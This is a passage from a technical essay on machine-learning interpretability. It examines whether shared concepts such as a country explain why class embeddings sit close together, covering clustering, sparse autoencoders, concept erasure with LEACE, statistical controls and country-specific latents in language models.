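Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight between two tokens, sᵢ is the total weight of token i's connections, m is the total weight in the graph, and δ(i, j) is 1 if the tokens are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The term sᵢsⱼ / 2m is the weight expected by chance. Like PMI, modularity therefore discounts connections to tokens that are connected to everything.

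Khatir and colleagues repeated the procedure within each community with smaller and smaller values of k. ALBERT's 30,000 tokens formed 8 communities with k = 100, 133 with k = 75 and 8,626 with k = 6. They compared the communities with a database of names and their popularity in each country, and with another of countries, states and cities. Precision is the share of a community's tokens that the databases confirm. Several of ALBERT's largest communities combined personal names and places from one region:

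| Region | Tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK, Australia and New Zealand | 1,011 | 0.88 |
| Western Asia | 390 | 0.68 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 282 | 0.69 |
| Europe | 215 | 0.74 |
| East Asia | 178 | 0.74 |

Within these communities, names and places formed separate smaller groups. A community can therefore group a surname with a city from the same region rather than with surnames from elsewhere. This is better evidence for thematic grouping than a cluster of German towns, though people and cities appear together in news and encyclopaedias far more often than hats and dogs do.

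The figures for single countries need some caution. Khatir and colleagues named each community of personal names after its best-scoring country and listed only those with more than ten tokens and a precision above 0.5 for that country. The table therefore shows how clean the selected communities are but doesn't measure how often names from the same country end up together. One community had 83 tokens and a precision of 0.86 for Mexican surnames. For places, the precision was only 0.42 for Mexico and 0.41 for Germany, partly because of gaps in the database. For example, it listed "Carolina" as a city in Brazil, although the model had placed the token with the United States.

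Different models also have many of the same neighbours. Among the three nearest neighbours of each shared token, models with different designs had between 55% and 66% in common, where random vectors would have almost none. Accidental overlap from superposition can't produce this agreement. However, many of the nearest neighbours may be forms of the same word. T5 distinguishes capital letters, and about 80% of its tokens that differ only in capitals shared a community at k = 6. We can infer little about pairs like "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" from agreement on different forms of the same word.

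### Changing the clusters

Khatir and colleagues then tested whether changing a community changes what a model does. They computed the average and spread of the token vectors in the communities of Indian and Pakistani names, for two sizes each of ALBERT and T5. They then replaced each vector with a random one drawn around the same average, with 0.7 times the spread. This kept the names in the same region of the space but removed their individual positions.

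After further training to label parts of speech, the changed models were at most two percentage points less accurate than the originals. On questions designed to reveal stereotypes about nationality, the original models had fairness scores of 0.24 to 0.28, and the changed ones had scores of 0.72 to 0.76. Khatir and colleagues describe this as a 44% to 52% reduction in bias.

The scoring makes these results much weaker than they look. They first removed every question on which the original model had passed the fairness test. For each remaining question, they checked which of the two models was more likely to give the biased answer, so the two scores always add up to 1. Because only the original model's failures were kept, a model with random changes would also tend to look better. A fair comparison would use all the questions and include a model with an unrelated community scrambled.

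In another experiment, they gave all the tokens in a community the same vector, so that names such as "James" and "John" became indistinguishable, and trained ALBERT on standard language tasks. Its scores rose slightly on all eight tasks in the GLUE benchmark and were mixed on a harder benchmark. A token's community was apparently enough information for many of these tasks. The further training could also have helped the model adapt, so the experiment doesn't show how the original ALBERT uses the communities.

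### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each vector to a single group, but a photograph of a Chihuahua in a sombrero could belong with dogs, hats and Mexico. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set that it learns. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained SAEs on CLIP's image embeddings. For an embedding a, the SAE computes

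s = ReLU(W_Eᵀ a)

â = W_Dᵀ s = Σ_c s_c p_c

The matrix W_E turns the embedding into a much longer list of activations s, most of which should be zero. Each activation s_c belongs to one SAE latent and multiplies that latent's direction p_c, which is stored in W_D. The sum â should reproduce the original embedding. Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ‖s‖₁

SpLiCE minimises almost the same expression as an SAE, including the penalty that pushes most weights to zero, but its directions are fixed word embeddings. An SAE learns its directions from images and needs no words or labels at this stage.

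An SAE could clearly explain why two classes sit close together. Suppose it has latents for "Mexico", "hat" and "dog", whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the centroid of "sombrero" is 2 × Mexico + 1 × hat and the centroid of "Chihuahua" is 2 × Mexico + 1 × dog, their dot product is 4 and each has length √5. Their cosine similarity is therefore 4/5 = 0.8, and without the Mexico latent it would be 0.

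But the penalty can make "Mexico" disappear from the explanation, as happened when "fiesta" was added to SpLiCE's vocabulary. Describing the sombrero takes activations of 2 and 1, a total of 3, whereas a single latent pointing straight at sombreros would need only √5, or about 2.24. So with enough latents, the SAE can learn a separate one for each class, even though the cosine is still 0.8. With fewer, it may do better with one for Mexico that also helps describe tacos and street scenes. Two classes can therefore share a concept without sharing a latent, and whether they share a latent depends partly on the size of the SAE.

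To name a latent, Rao and colleagues compare its direction with CLIP's text embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity. This gave sensible names such as "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep". The "asleep" latent responded to sleeping animals of various species in four image collections.

In a user study, people looked at the images that activate a latent most strongly and rated whether the images shared a theme and whether the latent's name fitted. The SAE's latents had clearer themes than CLIP's own neurons, and their names were generally more accurate. Ratings were lower for latents whose direction was far from every word. Some of those latents were given names even though they had no recognisable theme.

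A latent's name can be misleading because it depends on which words are in the vocabulary. Rao and colleagues found two latents that responded to different types of bridge, but both were named for bridges in general. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary gave them different names. When "bridge" was removed instead, they were named "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges, although the latents themselves had not changed. If "sombrero" were missing from the vocabulary, a latent for sombreros could similarly be named "mexico", and we might think we had found a representation of the country.

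The names were nevertheless accurate enough to be useful in one experiment. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on the latents' activations to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, land birds were always on land and water birds always on water. They then kept only the latents with names related to birds:

| Test photographs | Before | Only bird latents | No bird latents |
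|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

People chose the latents by name, and removing them had the effect you would expect from their names. The classifier computes its answer from these latents, so the experiment shows what it uses, but doesn't show that CLIP uses the same latents when it compares an image with a caption.

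### Naming the neurons of an image classifier

For ordinary image classifiers, which have no text encoder, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe each neuron with pictures:

1. Find the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Thirty are enough for a stable result.
2. Crop each image to the part that matters for the neuron.
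3. Embed the crops with a version of CLIP and average the embeddings.
4. Compare the average with the text embeddings of a list of labels.

The average embedding places the neuron in CLIP's space, where we can search for it with words, cluster it with other neurons or compare it with neurons from another network. To name the neuron, Dreyer and colleagues take its similarity to each label and subtract its similarity to an empty text. If no label is more similar to the neuron than the empty text is, the neuron stays unnamed. Choosing the nearest word would name it even if nothing on the list fit.

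The researchers applied SemanticLens to a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet. They grouped the neurons by label to get an overview of the network, and found more than a hundred related to dogs. Some of the neurons that contribute to the class "ox" had no suitable label. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. The training data includes images of farmers ploughing with oxen, with palm trees in the background, and some images have watermarks.

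The neuron for Indian people was also highly relevant to the classes "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw". This is close to the pattern we are looking for, because a network that was never given the word "India" uses the same neuron for an animal, a shop, a measuring instrument and a vehicle. However, Dreyer and colleagues didn't measure whether these classes are close in the embedding space. The link also seems to come from the people in the photographs, so "Indian person" describes the neuron better than "India" would. Before calling it "India", we would want it to respond to Indian buildings or dishes with nobody in the picture.

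They tested the influence of such features with generated images. An Indian person, a palm tree or a cart had little effect alone. Pictures containing only one of them scored clearly lower for "ox" than real pictures of oxen did (AUC above 0.98). When a picture contained all three but no ox, "ox" was among the network's top five classes more than half the time, and the AUC fell to 0.91.

Another comparison shows how appearance can link unrelated classes. One ResNet-50 used the same mop-like feature for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat of long white cords. A version with more extensive training had a separate feature for the dog. If the shared feature brings the two classes together, more training may weaken the link, as it weakened the effect of shared attributes in the experiments with coloured shapes.

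SemanticLens also measures a neuron's clarity, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of its example images. Dreyer and colleagues note that clarity is low both when the images are full of distracting details and when the concept is abstract and the examples seem unrelated at first. A neuron for Mexico that responds to hats, dogs and dishes could therefore get a low score even if it represents the country well. Discarding unclear neurons before looking for shared concepts may remove those that connect different kinds of things.

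### What is lost by naming first or last?

Choosing the vocabulary first can lose information that the listed concepts don't capture. Rao and colleagues compared their SAE latents with four methods that start from a list of concepts, all using the same version of CLIP. A classifier trained on the latents reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 73.3% of one trained on the original embeddings. The other four methods reached 59.6% to 72.2%. This advantage comes from the learned directions and doesn't depend on their names, so changing a latent's name from "bridge" to "prague" wouldn't affect the accuracy.

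Naming latents after finding them can make the description less accurate, even when the right words are available. In a smaller test, Rao and colleagues used scene photographs whose attributes people had already labelled, with those attributes as the vocabulary. Predicting the attributes from the named latents gave a Jaccard index of 18.3%, while comparing the images directly with the attribute names gave 22.0%. If we already know which concept we want to test, it may be better to look for it directly than to hope that one latent corresponds to it.

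Choosing the vocabulary in advance also makes it easier to find out that a name is wrong. If we decide what counts as Mexican before looking at the vectors, we may find that "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" have no particular connection to that concept. A name chosen afterwards is picked to fit the examples, so its fit to them isn't evidence that it is right. We can partly fix this by naming a cluster or latent from half of its examples and using the name to predict the other half. As with the probe for "Mexico", the images for this test should include Mexican dishes and buildings, with costume hats from other countries as a control.

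## How can a shared concept be tested as the cause of closeness?

A useful test of whether Mexico explains the closeness of "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" has to be one that Mexico could fail. We could run it in five steps:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the concept, the pairs of classes, the layer, the kind of vector and how large a change would count.
2. Estimate a concept vector for Mexico from pictures that show neither sombreros nor Chihuahuas.
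3. Erase this vector from the centroids of the two classes.
4. Measure how much the cosine similarity of the centroids changes.
5. Do the same with control concepts and control pairs, and compare.

The result helps show whether the closeness depends on the concept of Mexico. Finding out whether the network uses that concept to classify photographs requires a separate test on its predictions.

### Erasing a direction

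Concept erasure removes the component of a vector that carries a concept. The simplest method scales the concept vector v to length 1, which gives u = v / ‖v‖, and then computes

x′ = x − (x · u) u

The dot product x · u measures how far x extends along the concept's direction, u. The formula subtracts that component from x, leaving a vector at right angles to u.

Suppose the first coordinate represents the tie to Mexico, and the centroids of "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Setting the first coordinate to 0 leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), and the cosine falls to 0, so the tie to Mexico accounts for all of the closeness in this example.

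Now suppose the centroids are (0.5, 0.7, 0.51, 0) and (0.5, 0.7, 0, 0.51), where the second coordinate records how often a person appears in the picture. The lengths are again almost exactly 1, and the cosine is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74. Erasing the Mexico axis lowers the cosine only to 0.65, while erasing the person axis lowers it to 0.49. A probe would find Mexico in both centroids, but the person axis contributes more to their closeness.

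In this example, the shared concept "Mexico" contributes 0.25 of the 0.74 cosine, about a third, but erasing it lowers the cosine by only 12%, because erasure also shortens the vectors and the cosine divides by their lengths. A researcher could honestly report either figure, so it is best to choose the measure in advance.

If c is the original cosine, and p and q are the cosines of the two vectors with the concept's direction, the new cosine is

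c′ = (c − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

The formula shows that erasure can also bring vectors closer. If only one of them contains the concept, q is 0 and the cosine moves away from zero. If p and q have opposite signs, the concept was pushing the vectors apart.

### Why the concept vector must come from other examples

Suppose we estimated "Mexico" by averaging the two class centroids. If they have the same length, erasing their average always leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, so the cosine falls to −1. The same would happen with "fire engine" and "teapot", so the test would seem to confirm a shared concept whether or not one exists. Estimating "Mexico" from many classes that include these two reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

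Averaging other Mexican pictures isn't enough to isolate the concept either, because embeddings often all point in similar directions. The vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8 only because of their third coordinate. If every embedding in the network has a large third coordinate, the average Mexican picture does too, and erasing that average mostly removes what all the embeddings share. Almost every pair of classes would then move apart, not just the Mexican ones.

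The usual way to isolate a concept such as Mexico is to subtract the average embedding of comparable pictures from elsewhere from that of the Mexican pictures, so that whatever all the pictures share cancels out. We could compare dishes with dishes and street scenes with street scenes. But if the Mexican pictures are sunnier than the others, the difference will also reflect the lighting.

### A more thorough eraser

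Erasing one direction may not remove a whole concept. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Medium Is Not the Message* that early researchers tried to remove bias from word vectors by projecting out a single direction, but later researchers could still recover the bias from what remained. Our test could therefore give a false negative, in which the cosine barely falls because much of the Mexico concept is still in the embeddings.

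Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at detecting a concept if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every value of the concept. The "if" half follows because, under a standard (convex) measure of error, a linear classifier does at least as badly on the real vectors as it would if each were replaced by the average of all vectors with the same concept value. When those averages are equal, the replaced vectors are identical, so the classifier makes the same guess for all of them.

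Many edits achieve this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least on average. It first whitens the data, which means transforming it so that it varies equally in all directions without correlations. It then projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and finally undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, such as Mexican or not, the method reduces to

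x′ = x − s(x) δ, with s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The number s(x) is a linear estimate of how strongly the vector x expresses the concept "Mexican".

Suppose two coordinates each have average 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and only the first differs on average between Mexican and other pictures. Simple projection sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE sets it to 0.6 times the second coordinate, which is its predicted value given the second. Both methods make the two groups' averages equal, but the mean squared change is 0.64 with LEACE and 1 with projection.

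The two methods produce different vectors, so they can give different cosines. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that they coincide when the data have zero mean and are already white. On real embeddings, it would be reassuring if both methods lowered the cosine between "sombrero" and "Chihuahua".

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even after LEACE makes two groups' averages equal, a linear score can still help tell the groups apart by ranking. Suppose nine out of ten Mexican pictures score 1 on some direction, the tenth scores −9, and all other pictures score 0. Both groups average zero, but a random Mexican picture outranks a random other picture 90% of the time, an AUC of 0.9.

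The averages can also be equal over all pictures while Mexican hats still differ from other hats, if Mexican dogs differ from other dogs in the opposite direction. Checking the erasure separately among hats and among dogs would reveal this. LEACE also can't remove a concept that only a non-linear probe could read, like "country" in the puzzle classifier.

LEACE removes at most one direction when it erases a concept with two values. If we erased "country" as a concept with 50 values, LEACE could remove up to 49 directions, and a fair control would have to remove the same number.

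### What happens when researchers erase a concept

Fan and colleagues erased concepts from text embeddings to see how each text's neighbours changed. One of their collections contained summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. The main direction of variation in the embeddings of German and French summaries separated the two languages almost perfectly, so a summary was often closer to others in its own language than to its translation.

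With the E5-base encoder, the translation was the nearest neighbour for only 17.8% of summaries in the German and French collection. This rose to 74.8% after the researchers used LEACE to erase language from the embeddings. Erasing the language direction can bring translations closer. For example, if two translations have a cosine of 0.2, and their cosines with the language direction are 0.6 and −0.6, erasing it raises their cosine to (0.2 + 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.875.

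The effect was much smaller where the rest of the embedding contained little information to use for matching. With MiniLM, a small model, the share rose from 0.8% to 3.0%. For French and Italian, which E5-base already placed close together, the share rose from 82.1% to 97.9%. Across the collections of paired documents, the improvement tended to be larger when a single direction accounted for more of the variation (a correlation of 0.79).

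This is good evidence that erasing a named property can rearrange neighbours in the way one would expect from the name. Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same documents they tested, but this is less of a problem than it sounds, because they fitted it using only language labels, with no information about which summaries match. Using the same data for fitting and testing would be a bigger problem for a Mexico eraser fitted with sombreros labelled as Mexican.

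Fan and colleagues had a favourable setting, since the same court decisions existed in each language. Almost all sombreros, by contrast, are tied to Mexico, so erasing Mexico may remove part of what distinguishes a sombrero from other hats. Fan and colleagues warn that erasure also changes the remaining components when content and the erased property depend on each other. They found no improvement when they erased the source of English news articles, which came from dozens of outlets with only a few articles each. Erasing a country would probably run into a similar problem if it had only a few example pictures.

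### Testing predictions instead of angles

The angles between label representations are a poor target for erasure, because adding one vector to all of them changes the angles but not the predictions. We can avoid this by looking at the log-odds of two labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which in a softmax classifier equals f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)). If we move the embedding along a concept vector v by an amount α, the log-odds become

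(f(x) + αv) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) + αv · (g(a) − g(b))

The change is therefore αv · (g(a) − g(b)). Adding the same vector c to every label vector doesn't affect it, because (g(a) + c) − (g(b) + c) = g(a) − g(b). Stretching the embeddings and compensating in the label vectors doesn't affect it either, as long as we stretch v with the embeddings.

We can try this on the earlier classifier with the labels sombrero (1, 3), Chihuahua (1, −3), fedora (−1, 3) and poodle (−1, −3), where the first coordinate stands for Mexico. Moving an embedding by v = (1, 0) has these effects:

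| Labels compared | Difference of label vectors | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| sombrero, fedora | (2, 0) | +2 |
| Chihuahua, poodle | (2, 0) | +2 |
| sombrero, Chihuahua | (0, 6) | 0 |

A change of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The Mexico vector raises the odds of the sombrero over the other hat, and of the Chihuahua over the other dog, by this factor, but leaves the odds between the sombrero and the Chihuahua unchanged. We would expect this of a concept that the sombrero and the Chihuahua share, even though their label vectors have a cosine of −0.8.

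Erasure works the same way. A photograph with the embedding (2, 3) gets log-odds of 4 for "sombrero" against "fedora", or about 98% to 2% between those two labels. Erasing the first coordinate leaves (0, 3), and the two labels become equally probable. If erasing the concept of Mexico made a real model label photographs of sombreros as fedoras, rather than as random other classes, that would be strong evidence that its last layer distinguishes the two hats by something like that concept.

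Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define a concept vector by how adding it to an embedding changes the output. Adding the vector for "animal" must make the output more likely to be about an animal, without making a mammal more likely relative to a bird. They prove that every token for an animal must then have the same dot product with the vector. This follows from the log-odds formula, because if "cat" had a larger dot product than "dog", adding the vector would make "cat" more likely relative to "dog".

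By this definition, all labels that belong with Mexico should have the same dot product with its vector, and all other labels should share a lower one. Real concepts will meet this condition only approximately, and "Mexico" may do so less closely than "animal" because its boundaries are unclear. A vector that has a higher dot product with "sombrero" than with "fedora", but not a raised one with "Chihuahua", would fail even an approximate version of this test.

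### Nonsense concepts

Park and colleagues also derived a geometric pattern for pairs of concepts in which one contains the other. In a suitably transformed space, the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". They reported that more than 900 concepts from WordNet fit this pattern in the language models Gemma and Llama 3.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that running the same code on made-up categories, each consisting of about a hundred unrelated words, produced the same right angles. The researchers also found right angles between joy and sadness, which they had expected to point in opposite directions, and even after replacing Gemma's label vectors with random, untrained ones. The paper's conference abstract calls such results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

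Part of the explanation is that the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions is usually close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model. Random subspaces are also nearly perpendicular. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of 88.7 degrees between them in a model with about 4,000 dimensions.

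The transformation is the other part. Park and colleagues whiten the label vectors, and with no more tokens than dimensions, the critics argue, whitening can put all of them at exact right angles. The critics' example has six tokens, a to f. They call the first three "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and call token a a "lant". Let the vector for "blegg" be the average of the first three token vectors, each of length 1. Its dot product with itself is 1/3, and so is its dot product with a. "Blegg" is therefore at right angles to "lant minus blegg", just as "animal" should be to "mammal minus animal", although the words mean nothing. (The published example uses the sum of the three vectors instead of the average, for which this relation doesn't hold. The average repairs it.)

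Park replied that high dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because the right angles disappeared when he paired concepts with random parents instead of their own. He also shuffled the label vectors among the words, which makes every category meaningless but keeps the smaller groups inside the larger ones. The right angles remained, so they can come from the overlap between groups alone. But when he estimated the parent and child vectors from separate halves of the words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled categories and remained for the real ones.

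A later study, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), also finds that the hierarchical arrangement is real. It traces the arrangement to how often words appear near each other, and concludes that exact right angles between concepts are not needed to produce it. The critics were right that the original evidence was too weak, but that doesn't mean the arrangement is absent.

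To test whether Mexico is the cause, we could compare it with nonsense concepts built from real pictures. We could choose random classes, call them "blegg", estimate a vector with the same number of pictures and the same subtraction as for Mexico, and erase it. If erasing "blegg" lowers the cosine between "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" as much as erasing Mexico does, the drop is not evidence that Mexico brings the two classes together.

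Erasing random directions is a much weaker control. In a space of 768 dimensions, the formula for the new cosine implies that erasing a random direction would usually change a cosine of 0.8 by less than 0.001. Erasing almost any direction that pictures vary along, such as brightness, would change it far more.

### Other countries, matched pairs and many tries

Other countries are better controls than nonsense concepts, which can't rule out a real but different concept, such as "festive" or "foreign". Erasing Mexico should lower the cosine between "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" but leave the one between "beret" and "French bulldog" mostly unchanged, and erasing France should do the opposite. If erasing either country lowers both cosines, the two country vectors probably contain something more general, such as outdoor scenes.

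The control pairs should be other combinations of a hat and a dog that don't share a country but otherwise resemble the original pair. They should have about as many training photographs, about as many people in the pictures, similar colours and backgrounds, and a similar starting cosine, since the size of the drop depends on where the cosine starts. If no hat and dog without a common country are as close as "sombrero" and "Chihuahua", that is informative, but it makes the comparison harder.

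Trying many concepts or pairs makes a lucky result likely. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, and some will be close for no interesting reason. If we test 50 countries as the shared concept for one pair and accept each result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, we should expect two or three false alarms. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.1%.

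The correction also determines how many nonsense concepts we need. The probability that the true concept beats all N nonsense concepts by chance is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 0.1% takes at least 999 of them. Beating only ten would happen by chance in one test out of eleven, though it may look convincing in a graph.

### A protocol from neutrino physics

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, put many of these safeguards together. They studied PolarBERT, a network that processes light signals from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, and estimates where each neutrino came from. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the network's 256-dimensional embeddings of simulated events. A latent then had to pass three checks:

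1. **Association.** It must distinguish events with a property from events without it, first in the data used to find it and then in new data.
2. **Selectivity.** It must still do so after the researchers match the events on other properties that could explain the difference.
3. **Causal relevance.** Removing or changing it must affect the network's output more than doing the same to comparable latents.

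They used separate events to train the autoencoder, find candidates, validate them and test their effects, and they fixed all thresholds beforehand. They point out that with 1,024 latents, some will appear strongly associated with a property by chance.

One latent responded to bright events with few noise-prone signals. It distinguished them from dim, noisy events with an AUC of 0.91 in new data. The AUC fell to 0.79 after matching events on the number of signals, the total charge, the number of reliable signals and the two angles of the neutrino's direction, so the latent was partly tracking these properties, but not only these.

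Yet removing it hardly affected the estimated direction. The error grew by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for control latents that are active about equally often. For scale, replacing the whole embedding with the average one changed the output by 56.4 degrees. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same embeddings to predict the size of the error. Removing the same latent raised the predicted error substantially, multiplying one plus its value in degrees by about 1.36, and the result held for all four autoencoders they trained. A concept can matter to one output and not to another, so a claim like "the network uses Mexico" should specify which output it is about.

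Another latent became more active as the total charge rose but failed the selectivity check. Removing it increased the error in the direction by 11 to 15 degrees. Making it more active also increased the error, so the first result doesn't establish that the network relies on brightness. The researchers think the latent supports the representation as a whole and don't count it as a validated measure of brightness. Similarly, a large fall in the cosine after we erase "Mexico" would show that the erased direction matters, but that direction might still represent something other than Mexico.

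To adapt the protocol to closeness, we would first check whether the Mexico vector picks out new Mexican pictures, then whether it still does after we match them with other pictures for people, colours and setting. We would erase the vector and measure the cosine only after both checks. Matching will be harder than in physics, where a simulation supplies the charge and direction of every event, because we have no comparable measurement of how Mexican a photograph is.

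### Spain or sport?

A published comparison comes close to our question with a real country. Simhi and Markovitch, who describe a text by the Wikipedia categories with the most similar embeddings, compared three sentence encoders on the phrase "FC Barcelona". They then checked the descriptions by measuring the phrase's cosine similarity with a sports team and with a phrase about Spain:

| Model | Cosine with "politics in Spain" | Cosine with "Miami Dolphins" | Top three categories |
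|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.57 | 0.42 | "Government of Spain", "Spanish people" and "Catalan culture" |
| SRoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.40 | "Teams", "Sport by city" and "Saints" |
| ST5 | 0.75 | 0.79 | two categories for sports teams and one for people in sports |

SBERT's description contains only Spain and Catalonia, and the phrase is closer to Spanish politics than to the American football team. In the other two models, the descriptions are mostly about sport and the phrase is closer to the football team. Simhi and Markovitch take this as support for the descriptions.

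"Government of Spain" might have ranked first because of some quirk in how SBERT represents that name. A similar result with "Politics in Spain" makes this less likely, which gives the description limited support. But the check uses the same cosines in the same space as the description, and the two phrases are almost paraphrases, so a vector near one will usually be near the other. The agreement shows that the description is consistent with the geometry, but not what causes the geometry.

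SBERT's cosine is 0.15 higher for Spain than for sport, while ST5's is only 0.04 higher for sport, and all of ST5's cosines are high. Each side has only one phrase, so a different choice of team or topic might reverse the smaller differences.

"Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a second example with the same structure. SBERT's top categories for it were "City-states", "New York City nightlife" and "Theatre by city", and the term's cosine was 0.74 with "New York" and 0.49 with "nuclear bomb". ST5's categories were all about nuclear technology, and the cosines were 0.79 with "New York" and 0.84 with "nuclear bomb". SRoBERTa's categories were a mix of military projects, nightlife and space programmes, and the cosines were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.36.

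SBERT may just be responding to the word "Manhattan", and in the first example to "Barcelona". A good control would be Barcelona SC, a football club from Guayaquil in Ecuador. If SBERT places it as close to "politics in Spain" as it places FC Barcelona, the city's name is enough to explain the result. Real Sociedad, a Spanish club with no place in its name, would test whether a connection to Spain is enough without a place name.

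To test whether Spain is the cause, we could estimate its vector from Spanish painters, dishes and rivers, minus their counterparts from other countries, and erase it from all the phrases. If "FC Barcelona" and "politics in Spain" are close in SBERT because they share Spain, their cosine should fall well below 0.57, while the cosine between "FC Barcelona" and "Miami Dolphins" should stay near 0.42. Erasing Italy or a nonsense concept should change neither cosine much. The experiment needs only a few hundred phrases and a model that anyone can download.

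## Do models link food, dress and places through a country?

Researchers have looked for representations of countries in neural networks since at least 2013, and they have found many links between a country and its capital, food or customs. A network could represent these links with one "Mexico" component that the vectors for sombreros, tacos and Chihuahuas all share, which would bring "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" closer together. Or it could store separate facts, one that connects tacos with Mexico and another that connects sombreros with Mexico, which would not bring "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" closer.

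### Capitals and region neurons

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google plotted the word vectors of several countries and their capitals. The arrows from country to capital were roughly parallel, although the training had included no information about what a capital is. One can therefore often find Germany's capital by adding the arrow from France to Paris to the vector for Germany:

Germany + (Paris − France) ≈ Berlin

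Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that the usual test excludes the three question words from the possible answers, and that the nearest vector is often one of them. Suppose France is (1, 0), Paris is (1, −0.05), Germany is (0, 1) and Berlin is (0.2, 1). Paris − France + Germany is then (0, 0.95), which points in the same direction as Germany. With Germany excluded, Berlin is the nearest remaining word, so the test counts the answer as correct. It does so only because Berlin is close to Germany, since the arrow from France to Paris is at right angles to the one from Germany to Berlin.

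The parallel arrows from countries to their capitals are a taxonomic pattern, because capitals are all one kind of thing. The closeness of Berlin and Germany is thematic, because a city and a country are different kinds of things. Both patterns support only the first of the three claims, that the concept can be read from the vectors.

Region neurons come closer to the case of the hat and the dog. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described them in CLIP's image encoder in 2021. A region neuron links very different things by theme, because it responds to many signs of one part of the world, including place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the local script. Some also respond to the right area of an unlabelled world map.

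A neuron like this adds to the dot product of any two pictures that both activate it. But how close the pictures are also depends on all the other neurons, and the evidence for region neurons is mainly the images and text that activate them. That evidence supports the first claim but only makes the second plausible. CLIP could have learned these connections from captions.

Similar neurons appear in location encoders, networks that turn geographic coordinates into embeddings. In an analysis from June 2026, one sparse neuron responded to a wedding canopy and a dance scene from the same region. The two scenes have little in common except the place, so the link is again thematic. But this is only one neuron with two examples, and it supports only the first claim. A link through place is also less surprising in a network whose input is a location than in one that receives only photographs.

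### Cuisine in a language model

Language models provide much more detailed evidence. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 4,334 statements about food, customs and daily life to look for SAE latents that distinguish 22 countries. About half the statements came from a collection of web sentences that each name the country they describe. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions not to name countries, nationalities or cities.

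For each statement, they recorded the highest activation that each latent reached on any token. They then computed the mutual information between the latent's activation A and the country C:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

This is the average PMI between activations and countries. It is zero if the activation doesn't help predict the country, and it grows the more the activation helps.

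Mutual information is higher for latents that cover regions than for latents that cover single countries. With 22 equally common countries, a latent active for every statement about Mexico and no others has a mutual information of 0.27 bits, compared with 1 bit for a latent that covers eleven countries in the same way. To find latents for single countries, Khanuja and colleagues therefore also compared each latent's activation for a country with its average activation over all countries.

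They examined the results most closely in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers. The names of the latents came from Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions that a language model has written after reading the texts that activate each latent. These are some of the latents for four countries:

| Country | Layer | Description |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3 | the word "Indian" |
| India | 11 | India, food and ethnicity |
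| India | 35 | Indian culture and cuisine |
| Mexico | 9 | Mexican cuisine and cultural elements |
| Mexico | 37 | locations in Mexico |
| Italy | 10 | Italian culture and cuisine |
| Italy | 40 | Italian cuisine |
| Russia | 37 | sanctions and international relations |

Khanuja and colleagues conclude that the early layers, from 0 to 15, mostly contain the names of countries and nationalities, while later layers contain richer knowledge such as cuisine and institutions. However, cuisine latents already appear in layers 9 to 12. The division also depends on the texts. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, 14.1% of the selected latents came from the first layer when every statement named its country. Adding the statements without country names reduced this to 0.17%.

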